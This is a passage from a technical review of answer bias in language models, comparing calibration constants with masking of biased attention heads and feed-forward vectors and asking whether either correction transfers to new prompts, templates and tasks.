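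The average score was 0.077. It fell to 0.024 when they picked the least biased of the five sets for each task, and rose to 0.119 when they picked the most biased. With two labels, the last two scores would mean average probabilities of about 52% and 62% for the favoured label. A typical change of demonstrations would have a smaller effect than switching between these extremes. But the score measures only the size of the bias, so two sets of demonstrations with the same score could favour opposite labels. A constant fitted on one set would then double the bias under the other.

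In 197 two-label tasks with eight demonstrations, Reif and Schwartz found that bias rose notably only when one or none of the demonstrations had the rarer label. The particular examples and their order can also change the bias, so an engineer cannot assume that the old constants still hold just because the new demonstrations have the same mix of labels.

### Letters, positions and new layouts

A constant for the letter A may also reflect a preference for the first position. This affects transfer, because the preference for letters seems more regular than the one for positions.

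Zheng and colleagues found that llama-30B preferred A and B on several benchmarks, while gpt-3.5-turbo tended toward C and B. Removing the option letters eliminated most of gpt-3.5-turbo's bias on both MMLU and ARC, where its RStd fell from 3.3 to 0.6. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered the average RStd by 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

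They attribute the bias that remains without letters to position. This bias varies from task to task, even within one model. For Llama-2 13B, removing the letters raised the RStd on MMLU from 7.5 to 9.6 but lowered it on CommonsenseQA from 10.2 to 5.8. Part of this difference may arise because answers are measured differently without letters.

PriDe does not separate the model's preference for a letter from its preference for a position. It reorders the option texts but always keeps A first, so the prior for A includes any preference for the first option. Dividing by the prior therefore removes both preferences at once, which Zheng and colleagues present as an advantage, but the advantage holds only as long as A stays first.

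None of these experiments moved a constant to a new template or to new symbols. Zheng and colleagues varied the option symbols, but they did not estimate a prior with one kind of symbol and apply it to another. Reif and Schwartz used one instruction per task, with similar wording around every instruction. The effect of a new template on frozen constants must therefore largely be inferred.

### Newer models and other kinds of task

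Calibration still reduces answer bias in more recent models when engineers refit it for each dataset. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared calibration with several alternatives, including their own training method. (They are a different group from the inventors of PriDe.) Their tests included four-option exam questions and judging tasks, in which a model picks the better of two answers.

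They also tested CalibraEval, a newer calibration method for judging tasks. It learns a curve that converts the model's probabilities into corrected ones, rather than learning one number per label. It fits the curve so that the verdicts stay the same when the two answers or their letters are swapped, and it needs no labelled examples.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and show RStd in percentage points.

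| Dataset | Type of task | Uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | exam | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| TinyMMLU | exam | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| GPQA | exam | 5.6 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| JudgeBench | judging | 21.6 | 10.7 | 26.3 |
| MT-Bench | judging | 36.4 | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| PreferenceBench | judging | 38.6 | 5.1 | 26.0 |

PriDe lowered the RStd in every row, but it re-estimated its prior each time from a small sample of the dataset being tested. These results therefore do not show whether a prior from ARC would have worked on MT-Bench. CalibraEval increased the RStd on GPQA and JudgeBench, which again shows that fitting a correction on the same dataset does not guarantee an improvement.

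The uncorrected column gives some reason to doubt that constants would transfer from exams to judging. This one model's bias is many times larger on the judging tasks, even though both types of task use the letters A and B. But RStd also depends on how close the decisions are. A small preference for A will change many verdicts if the model is nearly undecided between two answers, but few answers to easy exam questions. So the constants could be more alike than these figures suggest. Settling this would require comparing the priors themselves, or testing one type of task with a prior from the other.

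PriDe can also fail when the question format doesn't match its assumptions. Xu and colleagues adapted it to questions with several right answers and between 3 and 16 options. They estimated the prior on 10% of the benchmark and selected every option whose corrected probability exceeded a threshold. The share of questions for which the model selected exactly the right options fell in all seven models tested, for example from 14.7% to 8.9% in Mistral-8B and from 13.8% to 7.6% in Llama3-8B.

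Since the prior came from the same benchmark, a change of domain cannot explain this. Xu and colleagues note that it is unclear how to define a prior when several options are right. The threshold may also contribute. Their method, which selects one option at a time and includes the PriDe correction, beat the uncorrected version in all seven models. An engineer who applies constants to a new format should therefore check both the constants and the rule that turns probabilities into answers.

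### What it costs to estimate the constants again

The objection that constants "must be re-estimated" for every new setting is weak if re-estimation takes little compute. The table shows how many extra model runs each method needs.

| Method | Extra runs for a new setting | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 3 | none |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 | about 50 unlabelled texts |
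| Leave-one-out calibration | one per demonstration | the labelled demonstrations already in the prompt |
| Batch calibration | none | all the inputs, before the first answer |
| Prototypical calibration | up to one per example | hundreds of examples from the task |
| PriDe, four options | 3 for each question in the sample | unlabelled questions |

With 1,000 four-option questions and a sample of 5%, PriDe needs 150 extra runs, or 15% more. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues write that calibration typically requires a lot of computation because of repeated sampling or optimisation. That seems too strong for PriDe on exam questions, and clearly too strong for contextual calibration. Estimating the constants again adds little computation for anyone who processes thousands of inputs with one prompt.

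Calibration adds much more computation per question when each prompt serves only a few inputs. Some systems choose new demonstrations for every question, so no two questions share a prompt. Contextual calibration would then take four runs per question instead of one, and domain-context calibration would take 21. PriDe could no longer estimate a prior from a sample of questions and reuse it for others with the same prompt. An engineer would have to run every question in all four orders or accept a prior from other prompts, which is a frozen correction.

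Long lists of options also require more runs, because PriDe needs one for each place in the list. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the number of runs rose 54%, from 1,650 to 2,534. If a provider returns only text, the engineer has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Zheng and colleagues used 100 answers per prompt. At that rate, one question in four orders takes 400 answers, and every later question still takes 100.

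Domain-context calibration needs texts from the new domain, which an engineer may not have before the first users arrive. Batch calibration needs a full batch, so it does not suit a service that has to answer each request immediately.

Checking the new constants can take more work than estimating them. Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's score on the tweets slightly with eight demonstrations and lowered it by about 15 points with none, and an engineer could not have predicted either result from the constants alone. For option letters, an engineer can move the option texts to different letters and see whether the answers follow them, which requires no labels. Classes such as "positive" and "negative" allow no such check, so the engineer needs labelled examples. Reif and Schwartz set aside 32 per task to measure the bias that remained.

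Re-estimation also requires someone to notice that the setting has changed. The advice to update the prior before a predictable change of domain does not help a company whose customers write and edit their own prompts without telling it. Unless the company estimates new constants for every prompt it receives, it will keep applying its old ones to demonstrations and templates that no one has tested.

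## How is a bias traced to components, and do the same ones recur?

A frozen mask would suit a company that cannot keep track of its customers' prompts, but only if the same components cause the bias in most of those prompts. Zhou and colleagues offer the most direct evidence, because they ran one search on many prompts, counted which components it selected, and found that some recurred. Other researchers have found that models also use much the same heads to answer multiple-choice questions from task to task. Neither finding shows that the same components cause the bias each time.

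### How the search works

The engineer first applies the logit lens to each feed-forward vector. This gives c numbers, g_1 to g_c, one for each label. Each number is the amount that one unit of the vector adds to that label's logit. If a label has several tokens, only the first counts. The engineer then runs a small sample of inputs under the chosen prompt and records the vector's coefficient m for each input.

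A vector counts as biased if it passes three tests, each with its own threshold T:

relatedness: g_1 + g_2 + … + g_c > T1

bias: the average over the labels of |g_j − mean of all g| > T2

low variance: (standard deviation of m) / (mean of m) < T3

The relatedness test discards most vectors because they have little to do with the labels. The bias test keeps those that favour some labels over others. Its printed formula averages the signed differences from the mean, which always gives zero, so Zhou and colleagues must have intended absolute or squared differences. Only the low-variance test separates bias from useful signal. A vector that favours "positive" only when the review is positive can pass the other two tests, but its coefficient will vary too much between reviews to pass this one.

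For example, suppose a vector's label logits are 0.9 for A, 0.3 for B, and 0.2 each for C and D (invented numbers). They add up to 1.6, and their average distance from the mean is 0.25. If the vector's coefficients on four questions are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, the ratio in the third test is about 0.04, and the vector adds about 1.8 to the logit of A on each question. If the coefficients are 0.1, 3.9, 0.2 and 3.8, their mean is still 2.0, but the ratio rises to about 0.93. The coefficient then depends on something in the questions, and the search would probably not select the vector.

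The tests for attention heads are similar, but a head has no fixed vector, so the engineer applies the logit lens to its output at the last prompt position for each input. The first two tests use averages over the inputs. The third computes the ratio for each label's logit and averages the ratios, giving more weight to labels with larger logits.

Zhou and colleagues try every combination of thresholds on a grid. For each one, they mask the components that pass and measure the average label logits on 20 examples per class. They keep the combination that brings these averages closest to equal. They use the examples' labels only to give every class equal weight. Many combinations select the same components, so the search takes less work than the size of the grid suggests. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, 80 combinations for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different masks.

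The grid search picks the mask that brings the remaining contributions closest to cancelling out in the source setting. The procedure does not check whether they still cancel out under another prompt.

The tests can also miss important components. A vector that adds 0.6 to the logit of "positive" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit of "negative" strongly favors "positive", but it fails the relatedness test at any threshold above zero because its label logits sum to zero. The search also misses heads that affect the answer only through later layers, because the logit lens does not show indirect effects.

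### One bias, more than one mask

Zhou and colleagues also masked only the feed-forward vectors, or only the heads. They re-fitted the masks for each prompt. The table gives some of the accuracies for Llama-2 7B with one demonstration per class. The TREC task is to sort questions into six types.

| Dataset | No mask | Feed-forward vectors only | Heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
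| TREC | 72.9 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 |
| ARC | 51.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| MMLU | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 67.1 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 |

On the film reviews, each mask alone raised accuracy by seven points, and using both added only 0.3 more. The masks share no components, since one contains only feed-forward vectors and the other only heads. Several components probably bias the answers in the same direction, and removing either group moves the cut-off close enough to the right place. An engineer who tried only one mask might therefore have concluded that it contained the source of the bias.

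On the other three datasets, the heads accounted for most or all of the improvement. Accuracy is an indirect measure of bias, but these results suggest that the mix of components behind the bias differs between tasks. Masking only feed-forward vectors worked on film reviews but would have barely improved accuracy on TREC or ARC, even after fitting the mask again.

### The head that follows the last demonstration

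Zhou and colleagues used this search to find head 29 of layer 16 in Llama-2 7B, the head described earlier that attends mostly to the last demonstration. They studied it on SST-2, with one positive and one negative review in the prompt. They measured its attention to each demonstration's label words, because earlier work had found that models gather information about a demonstration at those words. The head's output favoured the label it attended to more.

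This example illustrates the search but does little to validate it, because the search selects heads with lopsided, steady output, and head 29 would therefore be expected to have it. Reversing the order of the demonstrations was more informative, because the head kept following the last demonstration even though that demonstration now had the opposite label. For a head like this, a mask should transfer better between orders than a calibration constant.

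In a second case study, on ARC questions without demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues found two causes of a preference for A. The feed-forward vectors favoured the letter A, while one attention head favoured the first option, whatever the right answer was and however the options were ordered. Both push the model toward A when A is listed first, but they would push it toward different options if D came first. A mask covering both causes could still work in that layout if the components kept the same preferences. The study used only 12 questions for each right letter, too few to show how often the two causes occur together on exam questions.

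### What the overlap counts show

To see which components recur, Zhou and colleagues repeated the search five times with different demonstrations and counted how often it selected each component. Several components recurred within a single dataset. ARC and MMLU also shared some components, as did datasets from different tasks.

The same heads are unlikely to recur often by chance. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads. If five searches each picked ten at random, about one head would appear in two or more searches, and the chance of any head appearing in three or more would be only about 1%. So heads that the search selects repeatedly probably have something lasting in common.

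A frequency count does not record which label a component favours. Head 29 could count as biased in two runs while pushing toward "positive" in one and "negative" in the other. This doesn't matter for masking the head, but it means the same components can recur on the list while the direction of their bias changes. A component could also drop off the list because the thresholds changed between runs, even though its behaviour did not.

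The count also omits how much each component contributes. A few recurring heads might account for only a small part of the total bias, with the rest coming from different components under each prompt. The count would still show a clear overlap, but a frozen mask of the recurring heads would leave most of the bias in place.

The overlap between ARC and MMLU is weaker evidence than overlap between unlike tasks, because Zhou and colleagues used the same template and the same letters, A to D, for both benchmarks. Only the questions and demonstrations differed, whereas between unlike tasks the template and labels change as well. However, the counts include no test in which only the template changes, so they cannot separate the template's effect from that of the task.

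Zhou and colleagues list eight attention heads that the search often selected, and they masked all eight on several tasks. The list includes head 29 in layer 16. If the heads are numbered as in the case study, this is the head that follows the last demonstration. Its frequent selection would make sense, since a preference for the last demonstration can arise in any task whose prompt contains demonstrations.

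*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) also provides slight evidence against recurrence. It compares how strongly each head in a Qwen model contributes to unfair answers under direct-answer prompts and under step-by-step reasoning prompts. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.29 to 0.49, depending on the calculation. But the estimate comes from nine examples, and unfair answers are a different problem from a preference for a letter or label.

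### Do models choose answers with the same heads each time?

Researchers know more about how models pick the right option than about what biases the choice. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to study how models pick the right option. They ran a model on a question whose right answer was A, then rearranged the options so that the right answer was B and ran it again. They copied the stream at the last position of one layer from the second run into the first. If the model then answered B, that layer already contained the information that decided the answer.

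In Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 was decisive on two very different tasks: HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and an easy task in which the prompt states the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"). Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the layer's effect to a single attention head. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable, mostly through one to four of the 32 heads in each layer. The logit of the correct letter rose in largely the same layers on MMLU.

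The important layers did change with the number of demonstrations, and when the options had unusual symbols such as Q, Z, R and X. With those symbols, copying the stream determined the answer only from layer 29 onward. Before that layer, Olmo gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although those letters weren't in the prompt. A small Qwen model made the same switch late, at layer 23. When the options were numbered 1 to 4, the letters A to D stayed improbable at every layer.

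In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined a much larger model, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They measured each component's direct contribution to the right letter on 128 MMLU questions from six subjects in which the model did well. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) made up 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question.

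The most important heads in Chinchilla attend to the letter of the right option and copy it into the answer. This mechanism works across some changes to the prompt but depends partly on the options being labeled A to D. Lieberum and colleagues tested it by compressing the signals that direct these heads' attention into three dimensions and using them on altered prompts. Removing the opening sentence or changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the compressed signals recovered only a third to half of the loss (the negative log-probability of the right letter). With numbers, Chinchilla did the task badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

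Whether the question comes before or after the options seems to matter less. In tests on three Llama 3 models, nearly the same heads contributed most to the correct letter in both layouts. Each test used a task on which the model was over 90% accurate in both.

The same heads can also work better with some option symbols than with others. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which covers models that answer questions about images, selected heads on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another. The choice of heads carried over, but on both benchmarks accuracy was higher with the symbols for which the heads attended more decisively to a single option, with a correlation of about 0.93.

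These studies mostly describe correct answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only questions that the models got right, and from each of three model families they chose the model that performed best across different answer letters and orders. This is a sensible way to learn how a model selects an answer, but it excludes most cases in which a bias determines the answer.

A component can favor one letter without biasing the whole model. Some of Chinchilla's 32 heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that several such heads could together form a working method for choosing the answer, and their pushes toward different letters could also cancel out. Masking only the head for B might then create a bias against B.

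### Stable positional profiles

A preference for recent text might also be built into a model. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributes to predicting the next word at each layer. They moved the window along a text one word at a time, so the same words appeared at every position.

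They tested four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B, on eight texts and on one text with its words scrambled. The profiles from different texts, including the scrambled one, correlated at more than 0.99. In early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for about 30 to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions had counted equally. This share grew with depth, until the final layer relied almost entirely on the last word.

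This is good evidence that some positional preferences do not depend on the text's content. It is weaker evidence about how strong those preferences are, because two profiles can correlate perfectly even if one is twice as steep as the other. Strength matters for transfer, at least when the correction is a calibration constant.

The task also differs from classification. Nearby words should often get more weight in next-word prediction, and a ten-word window is too short to hold a set of demonstrations. A preference for the last word doesn't imply a preference for the last demonstration's label, which may be dozens of words back. The profiles also describe whole layers, so they don't show which heads to mask.

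### Why a stable head can have an unstable bias

A head can do the same job under every prompt while its preference between the answer letters changes. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024) found such heads in Llama-2 7B, the model Zhou and colleagues studied. For each head, they compared the signal at the end of the prompt with that at the end of each option, and treated the best-matching option as the head's answer. They call the heads that answer well "select-and-copy" heads.

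Tulchinskii and colleagues found that heads 24 and 20 of layer 14 were the most reliable. When they combined results from prompts with different numbers of demonstrations, both heads ranked in the top 5% on each of four datasets. Both also performed well on an artificial task with up to 24 options. However, head 24 favoured B and C, while head 20 favoured A and D, and these preferences weakened as prompts included more demonstrations.

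This is limited evidence about the model's final answer, because the matching score omits the model's adjustment for distance in the text and does not measure how much a head adds to a logit. The two heads' opposite preferences may also partly cancel out.

Zhou and colleagues' search would probably not select these heads, because their output changes with the question. Tulchinskii and colleagues propose finding such heads without labelled data by looking for heads that both attend to the options and vary their choice, which is nearly the opposite of the low-variance test. The four most stable heads found by Tulchinskii and colleagues are all in layer 14, while the eight recurring biased heads listed by Zhou and colleagues are in layers 16, 18, 19 and 25. In this model, the most stable heads for choosing an answer therefore appear to be different from the biased heads selected most often.

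That separation helps because a bias mask that included select-and-copy heads could do far more harm than good. When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of the ten best such heads to zero, accuracy fell sharply on most datasets, sometimes below the level of random guessing. The low-variance test keeps useful heads out of the mask, but it also leaves uncorrected any preference they have for particular letters, such as choosing B too often.

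A prompt can also change which option a stable head attends to. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with a passage arguing for a wrong option. They found that a few heads in the middle layers largely determined the answer by copying whichever option they attended to. The pattern held in four model families and in a second task, choosing the best web source for a query.

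In Llama-3, the main such head was head 24 of layer 17. On questions where the persuasive passage had changed the model's answer, Sun and colleagues replaced only this head's attention pattern with the one from a run with a neutral passage. This raised the probability of the right option by 42 points on average, compared with 47 points when they replaced the head's whole output. They traced the change in attention to heads in earlier layers that read key words in the persuasive passage.

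The persuasion experiment shows how one head can favour different options under different prompts with the same weights. Persuasion differs from answer bias as defined here because it comes from a claim in the prompt about a particular option. If demonstrations or layouts redirect attention in a similar way, the head that copies the favoured option might recur in every search, while the components that direct it change with the prompt. Masking the copying head would then disable a step the model also needs for right answers, and masking the earlier heads that direct it would help only with prompts that act through them.

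## What happened when one fixed set of heads was switched off across tasks?

In a small follow-up experiment, Zhou and colleagues masked the same eight heads of Llama-2 7B on six datasets instead of searching for biased components on each prompt. Average accuracy rose from 70.84% to 73.98%, compared with 74.84% when they ran the full search on every prompt. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a fixed mask for answer bias. The result is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the mask transfers, because the heads may have been chosen partly using the same six datasets.

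### Eight heads, six datasets

The mask covered heads 11 and 29 of layer 16, heads 1 and 31 of layer 18, heads 10, 14 and 21 of layer 19, and head 21 of layer 25. Together they make up less than 1% of the model's heads. The fixed mask contained no feed-forward vectors.

Three of the datasets appeared earlier: SST-2 (film reviews), TREC (question types) and MMLU (exam questions). The other three are MR, a second set of film reviews; COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two statements given a premise; and RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Zhou and colleagues used one demonstration per class in each prompt and ran every dataset five times with different demonstrations. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets where they report it.

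| Dataset | Test items | No mask | Same eight heads | Heads only, new search | Full method, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 87.22 (6.03) | 94.32 (0.60) | 94.22 | 94.54 (0.62) |
| MR | 3,000 | 89.37 (1.83) | 92.43 (0.09) | 92.61 | 92.19 (0.37) |
| TREC | 500 | 72.92 (12.42) | 77.60 (4.75) | 80.68 | 80.80 (3.17) |
| MMLU | 2,000 | 41.73 (2.25) | 44.20 (1.14) | 44.67 | 44.83 (0.24) |
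| RTE | 277 | 66.21 (7.30) | 67.37 (4.60) | 66.55 | 67.65 (6.44) |
| COPA | 100 | 67.60 (2.30) | 68.00 (2.87) | 68.50 | 69.00 (2.74) |
| Average | | 70.84 | 73.98 | 74.54 | 74.84 |

The full method also masks feed-forward vectors, so the fairer comparison for the fixed mask is the column in which a new search selected only heads. That column's average, 74.54%, is calculated from the published accuracies. Using the fixed list instead lowered accuracy by about half a point on average, and nearly all of the drop came from TREC. On the other five datasets, the fixed and newly selected heads both averaged 73.3%. On TREC, the fixed mask produced only about 60% of the improvement from newly selected heads, so the list is probably missing some of the heads that bias the model on that task.

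The demonstrations changed from run to run while the eight heads stayed the same, yet the standard deviation on SST-2 fell from 6.03 to 0.60, as low as with a new search. It also fell on every other dataset except COPA. This is evidence that one mask can work for many sets of demonstrations. The eight heads probably include the one that follows the last demonstration, which would help explain this.

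The mask also did little visible harm, as average accuracy did not fall on any of the six datasets. It could have done more, because a head can recur across tasks when the model depends on it. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared the most important 3% of heads across seven datasets. Heads that help a model recognise which labels are available, largely by attending to the labels in the demonstrations, overlapped more between datasets than heads that help it match an input to the right label. A mask made of recurring heads could easily have disabled some of the heads that recognise labels.

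### How the fixed mask compares with calibration

Zhou and colleagues also tested three calibration methods on these datasets, re-fitting each one for every prompt. They did not compare these methods with the fixed mask, but the published accuracies allow the comparison. The calibration averages in the bottom row are again simple arithmetic.

| Dataset | Same eight heads | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | Prototypical calibration |
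|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.32 | 92.24 | 94.15 | 93.90 |
| MR | 92.43 | 91.77 | 92.35 | 91.39 |
| TREC | 77.60 | 76.44 | 77.16 | 74.92 |
| MMLU | 44.20 | 43.72 | 43.57 | 34.12 |
| RTE | 67.37 | 64.33 | 65.49 | 62.59 |
| COPA | 68.00 | 67.80 | 60.40 | 67.80 |
| Average | 73.98 | 72.72 | 72.19 | 70.79 |

The fixed mask has the highest accuracy in every row, even though the calibration methods were re-fitted. If the mask really was frozen, this result strongly favours it.

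The margins are small, however. On five of the six datasets, the mask beat the best calibration method by less than half a point. On the sixth, RTE, it led by 1.9 points, but all three calibration methods made the model less accurate there than it was without correction. The averages also depend heavily on single datasets. Domain-context calibration lost seven points on COPA, which has only 100 test items. Without COPA, its average trails the mask's by 0.6 points instead of 1.8. Prototypical calibration lost nearly eight points on MMLU. Zhou and colleagues fitted it on 200 training examples per class, whereas its inventors had used the test inputs.

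The comparison leaves out batch calibration and, more importantly, frozen calibration constants. Fixing the list of heads lowered the score by about half a point, but nobody knows how much fixing the constants would have lowered it.

A mask that beats re-fitted constants may not beat frozen ones, because a constant estimated on one prompt can be badly off even for that prompt, as the results on RTE suggest. The eight heads were the ones that several searches found most often, which probably averaged out some of the errors of any single search. Frozen constants averaged over several prompts might benefit in the same way. They could at least carry over between sets of demonstrations for one dataset, though not to new labels.

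### Were the test datasets really new?

The biggest doubt is about how Zhou and colleagues chose the heads. They picked heads that their searches had "frequently identified as biased", but they do not report excluding the six test datasets from those searches. MMLU was certainly among the datasets on which they had counted recurring components. If SST-2 and TREC were too, the experiment shows that one list can work on several tasks that helped produce it. That would still be useful to know, but it would not show that the list works on other tasks.

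The choice of datasets may also make the fixed mask look more effective than it is. Zhou and colleagues tested their main method on 12 datasets but the fixed mask on only six of them, without explaining why they chose those six. Masking heads selected by a new search each time raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points on the six datasets in the experiment, but by only 1.5 points on the six left out. On two of the latter, MNLI (which is similar to RTE) and CR (a set of customer reviews), masking even newly selected heads slightly lowered accuracy, so a fixed list would probably have done no better there.

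Some of the gains are also too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.4-point gain on COPA amounts to two more correct answers over all five runs. The 1.2-point gain on RTE is about three questions per run, while the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points with the mask and 7.3 without it.

One way to judge the gains is to estimate a standard error for each, the typical size of the error from having only five runs. If the masked and unmasked runs were independent, the results would be as follows.

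| Dataset | Gain from the fixed mask | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| MR | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| TREC | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| MMLU | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| RTE | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| COPA | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Only SST-2, MR and MMLU show gains of more than twice the standard error. SST-2 and MR are both sets of film reviews with the same template and labels, so the clear evidence comes from two kinds of task. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because if the masked and unmasked runs used the same demonstrations, the difference between them could vary much less than the table suggests. In that case, the gain on TREC in particular might be reliable.

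### Would any eight heads have done?

Zhou and colleagues did not mask eight random heads for comparison. The comparison matters because a model with a misplaced cut-off can become more accurate after almost any change that shifts its scores in the right direction.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* illustrates how much masking random heads can change a model's answers. It tested a method that masks ten heads to stop models from making unfair choices between social groups, which is a different problem from answer bias. With no heads masked, the Qwen model it studied gave unfair answers 76% of the time. When ten random heads from the same layers as the selected ones were masked, the rate ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on which heads were drawn. Someone who tried only one random set could have concluded that random masking reduces unfairness or makes it much worse.

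The eight-head mask raised average accuracy on all six datasets, though one gain was close to zero. A random mask would be expected to lower accuracy on some of them. Six gains would have a probability of 1 in 64 if the results were independent coin tosses, but they are not independent. Removing almost any eight heads from these layers might also weaken the influence of the demonstrations in general, which could help on every task where that influence is harmful.

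*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to be drawn toward material already in its prompt. Masking one shared set of 2 to 4% of the heads, for questions about many kinds of relation, reduced the average effect in six models from 2.02 to 1.11. Masking the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. When the prompt contained no distracting context, the shared mask lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, much less than masks chosen separately for each relation did. This shows that a shared mask can be specific and fairly harmless, although entrainment is not the same as a bias toward one label.

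Zhou and colleagues also reported only accuracy for the eight-head experiment. They did not report how often the model chose each label or how accuracy varied with the right answer, so how much answer bias remained under the mask is unknown. They tried a fixed mask on only one model, Llama-2 7B, released in 2023. Other models have different heads, so the list is of no use for them. At most, the finding that such a list exists could carry over.

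### Why steady accuracy across prompts is not evidence of transfer

Zhou and colleagues kept accuracy within 4 points across prompts when they varied the choice of demonstrations and the template on SST-2, and the order of the demonstrations on AGNews, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. But they searched for biased components anew for each prompt, so these experiments did not test whether a mask found with one prompt works with another.

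Nobody has reported how the fixed mask performs when a given task's template changes. The six datasets use five templates (only SST-2 and MR share one), but each dataset kept its own throughout, so the evidence that masking the eight heads works under varied prompts covers only changes of demonstrations.

### What later studies found

Zhou and colleagues called their eight-head experiment preliminary. By October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication, or a study that compiles a list of heads with an answer bias on some tasks and tests that list on others.

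Zheng, Yuan and colleagues independently tested the full method, including its search, on three newer models alongside PriDe, the calibration method for option letters. The table shows accuracies averaged over their four judging benchmarks and three exam benchmarks.

| Model | Tasks | Uncorrected | Masks | PriDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | judging | 54.0 | 66.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | exam | 51.5 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
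| Qwen3-8B | judging | 69.2 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | exam | 63.5 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | judging | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | exam | 70.5 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

The masks did slightly better than PriDe on Llama, but on Qwen3-8B they hurt performance on the judging tasks. The worst result was on RewardBench, where the masks lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%, while PriDe raised it to 80.9%. The share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders fell from 73.8% to 45.9%, so the masks increased the sensitivity to answer order or letters that they were meant to reduce.

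Step-by-step reasoning could account for part of the gains over the uncorrected models, since reasoning alone raised Llama's accuracy on six of the seven benchmarks. Llama's uncorrected scores come from runs in which it answered directly, while the scores that Zheng, Yuan and colleagues report for their own training method come from runs with reasoning. They do not specify which setting they used for the masks and PriDe.

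Zheng, Yuan and colleagues argue that masking risks removing useful features along with the bias. The results for Qwen3-8B are consistent with this but could have other explanations. They used a small sample of examples to find biased components and then masked them, but they don't say whether they repeated the search for each benchmark. If they did, the method failed on RewardBench even with a mask fitted to it. If they used one mask for all the judging tasks, the drop on RewardBench could instead be a failure of transfer.

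## Do other internal corrections work beyond the data on which they were found?

Some internal corrections do work beyond their original data, at least on new questions and on several tasks at once. But most of these studies tested the correction on tasks that had also helped to produce it, as may be true of the fixed eight-head mask. Only one of the four studies below concerns an answer bias in the strict sense. The other three correct related errors, but are relevant because they reused a list of components when something in the setting changed.

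### GPT-2's preference for A

In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2025) studied GPT-2, a family of four small models from 2019. They put five kinds of multiple-choice question into one template and kept only test questions whose right answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6% of the ARC science questions and on every question in a two-option task about names. In one example, swapping the option texts changed GPT-2 Small's logit for A only from 16.28 to 16.27.

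To find the cause, they used the logit lens to compare how much each feed-forward layer added to the logit for A and to the logit for the correct letter. In the layers that most favoured A, they took the ten feed-forward vectors with the largest contributions and kept those that favoured A by more than 4 logits. This search flagged vector 1853 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small in every case across the five datasets, and it flagged one vector in GPT-2 Large and one in GPT-2 XL just as consistently. This is good evidence that one component can push a model toward the same letter in many tasks, but all the prompts used the same template.

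A bias this steady should also be easy to calibrate. When Li and Gao filled the template with random words, the four models still answered A between 65% and 100% of the time. Constants fitted on one of these datasets might have worked on the others too, so GPT-2 is a poor test of which method transfers better.

The edit changes the model's weights permanently. Write w_A for the column of the output matrix that belongs to A, and w_c for the column of the right letter. Li and Gao replaced the flagged vector v with

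v − w_A + 8·w_c.

The search and edit used 90% of the questions, and the test used the remaining 10%. With vector 1853 edited, GPT-2 Small answered every held-out question correctly in all five datasets.

That score is too good to come from removing a bias. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, and the ARC questions are hard. A fixed push toward one letter would be right on about a third of them, because the right answers were spread over B, C and D. Either the edit used the right letter for each question, or the scoring accepted any letter except A. Li and Gao write that they did not use the right answers on the held-out questions, but their formula can't be computed without the letter c.

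The choice of test questions may also hide errors that the edit introduces. Li and Gao tested the edit on questions that the model had wrongly answered with A, so the model's score before the edit was necessarily zero. An edit that stopped the model from ever choosing A could not lower this score, even though the model would then miss every question whose right answer is A.

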